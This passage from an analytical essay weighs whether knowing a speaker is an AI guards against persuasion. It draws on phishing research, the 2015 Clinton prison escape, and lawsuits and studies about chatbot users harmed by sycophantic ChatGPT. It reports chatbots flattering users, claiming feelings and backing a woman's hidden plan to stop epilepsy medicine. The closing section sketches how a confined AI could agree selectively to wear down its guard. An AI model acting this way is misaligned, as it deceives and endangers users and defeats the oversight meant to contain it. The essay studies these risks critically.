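An employee also can't protect herself by refusing everything. Suppose she receives 200 genuine emails with links each month and one fake. Checking every one by phone, at three minutes a call, would take her ten hours a month and catch a single fraud. Her colleagues would spend as long answering, and her manager would soon tell her to stop.

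*Breaking Bad Email Habits* summarises a study by Williams, Hinds and Joinson of nine imitation phishing emails that a British public organisation sent to about 62,000 employees. People clicked more often when an email seemed to be urgent or from someone in authority, and authority had the stronger effect. Employees usually should do what their managers ask, and fairly quickly, so organisations can't train them to distrust every such request.

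A warning about the particular message would avoid the problem, and AI can help provide one. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, and it identified 97 percent of them. The models they tested did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. Claude also raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 genuine emails, so the true rate could be as high as about 15 percent. At that rate, an employee who receives 200 genuine emails a month would get about 30 false warnings, and would probably learn to ignore the warnings. Newer models should be more accurate, though they may also write phishing emails that are harder to detect.

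### A prison employee who knew whom she was helping

Prison staff are in a similar position to the guard. They know who the prisoners are and that some want to get out, and the rules forbid them to help. But on 6 June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in New York State, with tools from an employee. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who ran a tailor shop where prisoners worked, had hidden hacksaw blades in frozen hamburger meat, according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape*.

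The state's inspector general, Catherine Leahy Scott, investigated the escape and published a 150-page report in 2016. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*, it drew on more than 175 interviews, including ones with Mitchell and with Sweat, whom police had recaptured. Such an inquiry can trace how one failure led to the next, which a phishing trial can't. But it began because the prisoners had escaped, so it can't show how many others had tried the same thing and failed. Mitchell and Sweat also had reasons to make themselves look better.

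The men had months to persuade Mitchell. Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-Profile Escape* reports that prison officials were already looking into her relationship with Sweat in February 2015. Sweat spent 85 days preparing the route through the tunnels. Mitchell had become close to both men, and she told NBC after the escape that she had been depressed and they had paid attention to her. A person can know who is speaking and still misjudge whether the speaker's affection is real. Mitchell knew what the men had done and that they wanted to escape, but she may have been wrong about how they felt about her.

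Small favours were part of it too. News reports from 2015 describe Mitchell bringing in home-baked food and making phone calls for Matt. A corrections officer accepted paintings from Matt, gave him art supplies and other privileges in return, and carried the meat to him without searching it. The officer said he hadn't known there were tools inside. Each favour seems harmless by itself, and the next request is only a little larger than the last.

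Favours also isolate the person who does them. After Mitchell had broken one rule, she could not ask a supervisor about the next request without admitting it. In the NBC interview, she said that Matt had threatened her husband when she wanted to stop. If so, she was facing blackmail as well as persuasion, and she had most to hide from the people who could have protected her. Unlike an AI-box gatekeeper, Mitchell was free to consult others, but after what she had done, consulting them would have had serious consequences for her.

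According to prosecutors, she had agreed to drive the getaway car but backed out because she felt guilty (Christian Science Monitor, *12 prison employees placed on leave following escape*). Her refusal may have helped police catch the men, but they were already outside the walls. A gatekeeper who did the same would have won under Yudkowsky's rules, because she never opened a door herself. A capable AI might likewise need only something small from its guard and do the rest itself.

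Mitchell's help would probably not have been enough if other people had done their jobs. The prison was supposed to search employees' bags routinely but didn't, according to WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016). Guards should have noticed Sweat's absence in more than 400 prisoner counts while he was working in the tunnels, but they routinely skipped their rounds. The men chose a night when the guard on duty was one who didn't check the cells late. AP reports that the inspector general blamed the staff's chronic complacency.

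Someone had reported concerns about Mitchell, too, but officials did not investigate them fully. Two people with knowledge of the earlier investigation told ABC News that officials had questioned her about Sweat but decided they didn't have enough evidence to act (Margolin and Katersky, 2015, *Female New York Prison Employee Was Investigated For Alleged Relationship*). The inspector general found that the officials had not interviewed relevant witnesses.

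Escapes like this are very rare. New York's governor said at the time that nobody had ever broken out of the maximum-security part of the prison before, although it had held many thousands of people who badly wanted to leave and had years to talk to the staff. This is some evidence that people nearly always resist human persuaders when they know whom they are dealing with and have colleagues and locked doors behind them. But the walls, searches and counts would stop most prisoners even if they had persuaded an employee to help, so the rarity of escapes is not a clean measure of how often persuasion fails. Even after Matt and Sweat persuaded Mitchell to bring them tools, they had to cut through steel walls to get out.

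Prisoners probably manipulate staff into smaller breaches far more often than they escape, but few of those cases lead to a public inquiry. One case that led to an inquiry took place at the same prison in 2017, two years after the escape, when another civilian employee had an improper relationship with a prisoner, according to BTPM (2018). East Idaho News reports that the prison had changed its security procedures by then. Mitchell was already serving a prison sentence.

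## Chatbot users who knew it was an AI and still changed their lives

Some people who knew they were talking to ChatGPT have fallen in love with it, come to believe they had made historic discoveries, or stopped taking medicine they needed. They lost far more than participants in any persuasion experiment could. Joyce Mitchell also knew who she was dealing with, but the prisoners spent months winning her over because they wanted to escape. As far as anyone can tell, ChatGPT wasn't trying to get anything out of its users.

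### An engineer who thought it couldn't happen to him

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. A software engineer who writes as blaked thought Lemoine had lost his mind. About half a year later, in *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, blaked (2023) described falling in love with a chatbot himself.

One user had worked on AI for a few years and considered it the greatest threat to humanity's survival. On Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, he created Charlotte, who was supposed to be both his girlfriend and an advanced AI. He expected crude flattery, but the character discussed philosophy and answered his sarcasm with its own. Within days he was in love. The character asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment, and he began planning to rebuild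 it on a system with a better memory.

He always knew that he was talking to a language model, but he decided that this didn't matter. He reasoned that a human personality is also a kind of story that brain cells produce, so he and Charlotte were equally real. No AI label could have corrected him, because he already accepted that Charlotte was an AI and disagreed only about what followed from it.

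He wrote that if Charlotte had been a real advanced AI, he "might've been helpless to resist" letting it out. Of these users, he is probably the most like the guard, because he had believed for years that such a system would be dangerous. But he was guessing what he would have done. He had no way of releasing anything, and had told the character so.

He also helped persuade himself. When a reply made no sense, he regenerated it until he got a clever one. A commenter called this willful self-deception for the sake of a certain kind of experience, and blaked agreed. He had recently been through a breakup and was depressed. His attachment weakened when he restarted the chat and the character, now played differently, cheerfully described how it manipulated people. A system trying to win him over would have been more careful.

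### A discovery in mathematics

Allan Brooks, who runs a recruiting business in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for about two years to write emails and find recipes. In May 2025, he asked it to explain pi. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which his lawyers filed against OpenAI, this led to a theory that numbers change over time. ChatGPT called the theory revolutionary and later told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments. Brooks spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, about 14 hours a day. With its help, he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police.

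Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and once asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only within their conversation. This was a good guess, but ChatGPT told him it wasn't role-playing. Eventually he described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero, and he began to give up his belief in them.

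Lawyers wrote the complaint to win a case, but it reproduces many of the messages. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the full chats. He ran them through classifiers that OpenAI had developed for research with MIT. According to Futurism, the classifiers marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as "unwavering agreement".

There is therefore good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. Brooks's lawyers also allege, but have not proven, that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT addictive, knew it would harm some users, and caused his losses. In February 2026, a court order grouped his suit with similar ones as the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the order decides only how the court will handle them.

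### Other costly decisions

Brooks believed something absurd, but a person can also take a dangerous step for reasons that make sense to her. The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*, a Russian-language summary of a New York Times investigation, describes one such case. In January 2026, a 31-year-old programmer with severe epilepsy had lost her job at Amazon and needed another within weeks to stay in the United States. She felt that her medicine was slowing her speech and thinking. ChatGPT drew up schedules for reducing the dose to zero and approved of her hiding this from her doctor.

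She told ChatGPT at least 158 times that she was anxious about stopping her medicine. When she asked in her last days whether she should take it again, ChatGPT told her to hold out. She died in February, and the official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The journalists saw the chats, so there is little doubt about what ChatGPT advised. Her parents blame the chatbot in a lawsuit. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT.

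The programmer herself had raised the idea of taking less medicine, and ChatGPT helped her stick to that plan when she had good reasons to abandon it. A confined AI would instead have to get its guard to give up on confining it.

In other cases, outsiders know less about what the chatbot contributed. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Jacob Irwin describes him as a cybersecurity professional who used to write code, so he presumably understood computers better than most users. He had no earlier diagnosis of mental illness, and according to his lawsuit he spent more than 60 days in hospital with manic episodes and delusions (Steakin, 2025, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*). Police say that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges in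 a lawsuit that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025).

### How agreement can change a mind

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the conversations of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. A language model labeled the messages, and in a sample its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78 percent of the time.

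At least 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing to please them. In 37.5 percent, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. The chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2 percent of their messages, and all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Although these users knew they were talking to an AI, the chatbots misled them about what an AI is.

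Moore and colleagues had no comparison group and left out logs without signs of delusion, so their study can't show how often flattery leads to delusions. Chatbots may flatter millions of other users just as much without obvious harm.

Still, it is easy to see how constant agreement could mislead someone who reasons quite sensibly. An answer is evidence for an idea only if the answer would probably have been different had the idea been wrong. Using odds, the rule is:

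new odds = old odds × (chance of a "yes" if the idea is right / chance of a "yes" if it is wrong)

Suppose that Brooks began by giving his theory a 1 in 10,000 chance. He assumes that ChatGPT would endorse a correct theory 99 percent of the time and a wrong one 10 percent of the time. Each "yes" then multiplies the odds by 9.9, and after four of them he should think the theory about as likely as not:

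(1 / 9,999) × 9.9⁴ ≈ 0.96

If ChatGPT actually endorses 95 percent of wrong theories, each "yes" should multiply the odds that Brooks's theory is right by only about 1.04, and four of them should leave those odds almost unchanged. Repeated answers from one system are also likely to share the same mistake, so even 50 of them may add little to the first. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Brooks needed to know how often ChatGPT agreed with people who were wrong, and why telling him it was an AI wouldn't have helped.

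Long conversations probably make the problem worse. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so once one reply supports a theory, later replies tend to build on it. Moore and colleagues found that after a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or it may have been a sign that they were already deeply involved. OpenAI has said it is working to improve safeguards in long conversations.

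Memory can carry a belief from one chat into the next. OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, a month before Brooks asked about pi. But attachment doesn't require memory, since blaked became attached to Charlotte even though it forgot what blaked had told it after about half an hour.

Gemini may have helped Brooks mainly because it hadn't taken part in the earlier conversation. In a study described by The Insider, researchers in New York and London found that Gemini itself tended to support users' delusions, so it may not have been safer in general. If a fresh start made the difference, asking the original model in a new chat with its memory off might also have worked, but one case isn't enough to tell.

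Isolated users lose contact with people who might disagree. When Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was crazy, it replied that his brother hadn't seen how methodically Brooks had worked. Someone who spends 14 hours a day with a chatbot also has little time for anyone else.

### People who were already ill

Doctors and journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions or hallucinations. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that "AI psychosis" isn't a formal diagnosis. The term may be misleading if it suggests that the AI caused the illness, because many of these patients already had psychiatric problems.

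The best independent figures come from Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, and found 28 with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that made it worse. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

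Of the 28 patients, 24 had received outpatient psychiatric treatment before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. But 17 were having their first known psychotic episode, so doctors would have had no record of earlier psychosis as a warning. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness.

Individual cases show how hard it is to separate a chatbot's influence from other causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a young man who had been diagnosed with psychosis before he began to spend most evenings with a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), drugs set off the patient's mania, and the chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

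*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman with no history of psychosis whose chatbot encouraged her delusions. The delusions disappeared after hospital treatment but returned three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medicine, restarted prescription stimulants, and kept using chatbots intensively. Any of these could have contributed to the relapse.

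*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's tendency to agree and make things up. This explanation fits the records well but remains provisional. On this account, some people might have stayed well with either the vulnerabilities or the chatbot alone, so "was it the illness or the chatbot?" is a poor question.

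### From a rate to a number of people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and possible signs of heightened emotional attachment at 0.15 percent. Platformer applied these rates to the more than 800 million people who were using ChatGPT every week:

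800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people

A rate of 0.07 percent is about 1 person in 1,400. Most users would therefore never have met anyone in this position, even though there were enough such people to fill a large city. In a company with 300 employees, the same rate would give an average of 0.2 people per week. An AI that could reach the whole public would find many vulnerable people, but it might find none if it were confined to a laboratory.

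The count of 560,000 is uncertain, and OpenAI warns that its detection method produces false alarms. Suppose that 200,000 of the 800 million users had such symptoms, and that the method caught 80 percent of them but wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 of everyone else. It would then flag about 160,000 people correctly and 400,000 by mistake, for the same total of 560,000. The true number could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because people may hide their symptoms or describe them in ways the method misses.

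Even a perfect count would include people who were ill for other reasons and happened to use ChatGPT. It wouldn't show how many the chatbot had made worse, or how many had recovered with its help. OpenAI also counted users by the week, so the total for a year depends on whether the same people showed signs every week or new people did.

| Source | People counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
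| OpenAI | Active ChatGPT users | One week | 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| OpenAI | Active ChatGPT users | One week | 0.15% with possible signs of heightened attachment |
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients at one US medical centre | December 2022 to April 2026 | 28 of 215,712 (0.013%) with psychosis that chatbot use made worse |

Bergson and colleagues measured something different from OpenAI, although they write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's. OpenAI counted signs of illness among users, whatever the cause, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients whose doctors had recorded that a chatbot played a harmful role. Doctors who never asked about chatbots would have missed such cases, so 0.013 percent is probably too low for the Vanderbilt patients. A Danish review of psychiatric notes, cited by Moore and colleagues, found 38 patients whom a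 chatbot may have harmed, and it probably missed cases for the same reason.

These rates may also be out of date. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind many of the known cases, from ChatGPT in February 2026. In the company's own tests on difficult mental health conversations, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 92 percent of the time, up from 27 percent for the August version. But Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in chats with GPT-5, and OpenAI has published no later estimate of how many users show these signs.

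### Whether these cases show that knowing is no protection

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats these users as clear evidence that existing AIs can hack humans, since some destroyed their lives for no gain. The essay concedes that they were probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that more capable models will affect healthier people too.

The size of the losses supports part of this argument. Brooks knew he was talking to ChatGPT and suspected the right kind of error, but he went on for three weeks. This is good evidence that knowing the speaker is an AI doesn't protect everyone, even from a system much less capable than the ones those people fear.

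"Hack" also suggests that the attacker chooses the target and the result, which didn't happen here. Nobody picked out Brooks and set out to make him believe in a new theory of numbers. Hundreds of millions of people used these chatbots, and the known cases are the ones that went badly enough for doctors, lawyers or journalists to notice. Those cases don't show that a chatbot could persuade a particular person to believe a particular thing.

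Critics say that the users wanted the contact. That is fair to say of blaked, who designed a girlfriend, but it fits Brooks poorly, because he asked about pi. The critics are still partly right about both users, since neither had resolved to refuse anything. Both were also offered something pleasant, love in one case and a historic discovery in the other, while the guard would have to accept something she has promised to prevent.

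Many of the users were already ill, but that is only partly reassuring, because employers can't reliably identify everyone who might become ill, and an AI looking for help could seek such people out. The epileptic programmer doesn't seem to have been deluded. She was under pressure to find work and got bad advice that suited her immediate needs, which could also happen to a healthy guard.

The critics' third point is that the chatbots had no plan. A lawsuit by David Rosenthal, who had earlier psychiatric problems, provides some evidence for this. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, ChatGPT told him that he had every right to stop taking a mood stabilizer. But he acknowledges in the lawsuit that it urged him at other times to follow his doctor's orders. Its advice would have been more consistent if it had been trying to get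 him off his medicine.

*AI-Induced Psychosis*, a companion page to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that models can explain why encouraging a delusion is wrong and still encourage one, so they steer towards outcomes nobody asked for. The page is right that a system can do harm without being told to. But a system can tend to make conversations more dramatic without having an aim that it keeps pursuing when the user resists.

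This difference matters for the guard, because agreement takes people further in the direction they were already going. If she says she will never release the AI, a sycophantic chatbot will probably praise her judgment, which would strengthen her resolve. An AI that wanted to get out would have to agree selectively. It could respond warmly whenever she doubted her employer or wondered whether the AI was suffering, and say little when she mentioned the dangers. Over a year, her doubts could seem much better founded to her than they were, even if the AI never asked for anything. This resembles the politician and her useful adviser, except that the guard would supply most of the arguments herself.

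None of the chatbots in these cases seems to have done this, so nobody knows how well it would work. The guard could make it harder by regularly explaining her views to a colleague who hasn't read the chats, as Brooks did with Gemini. She would have to do so on a fixed schedule, because she might no longer want a second opinion by the time she needed one.
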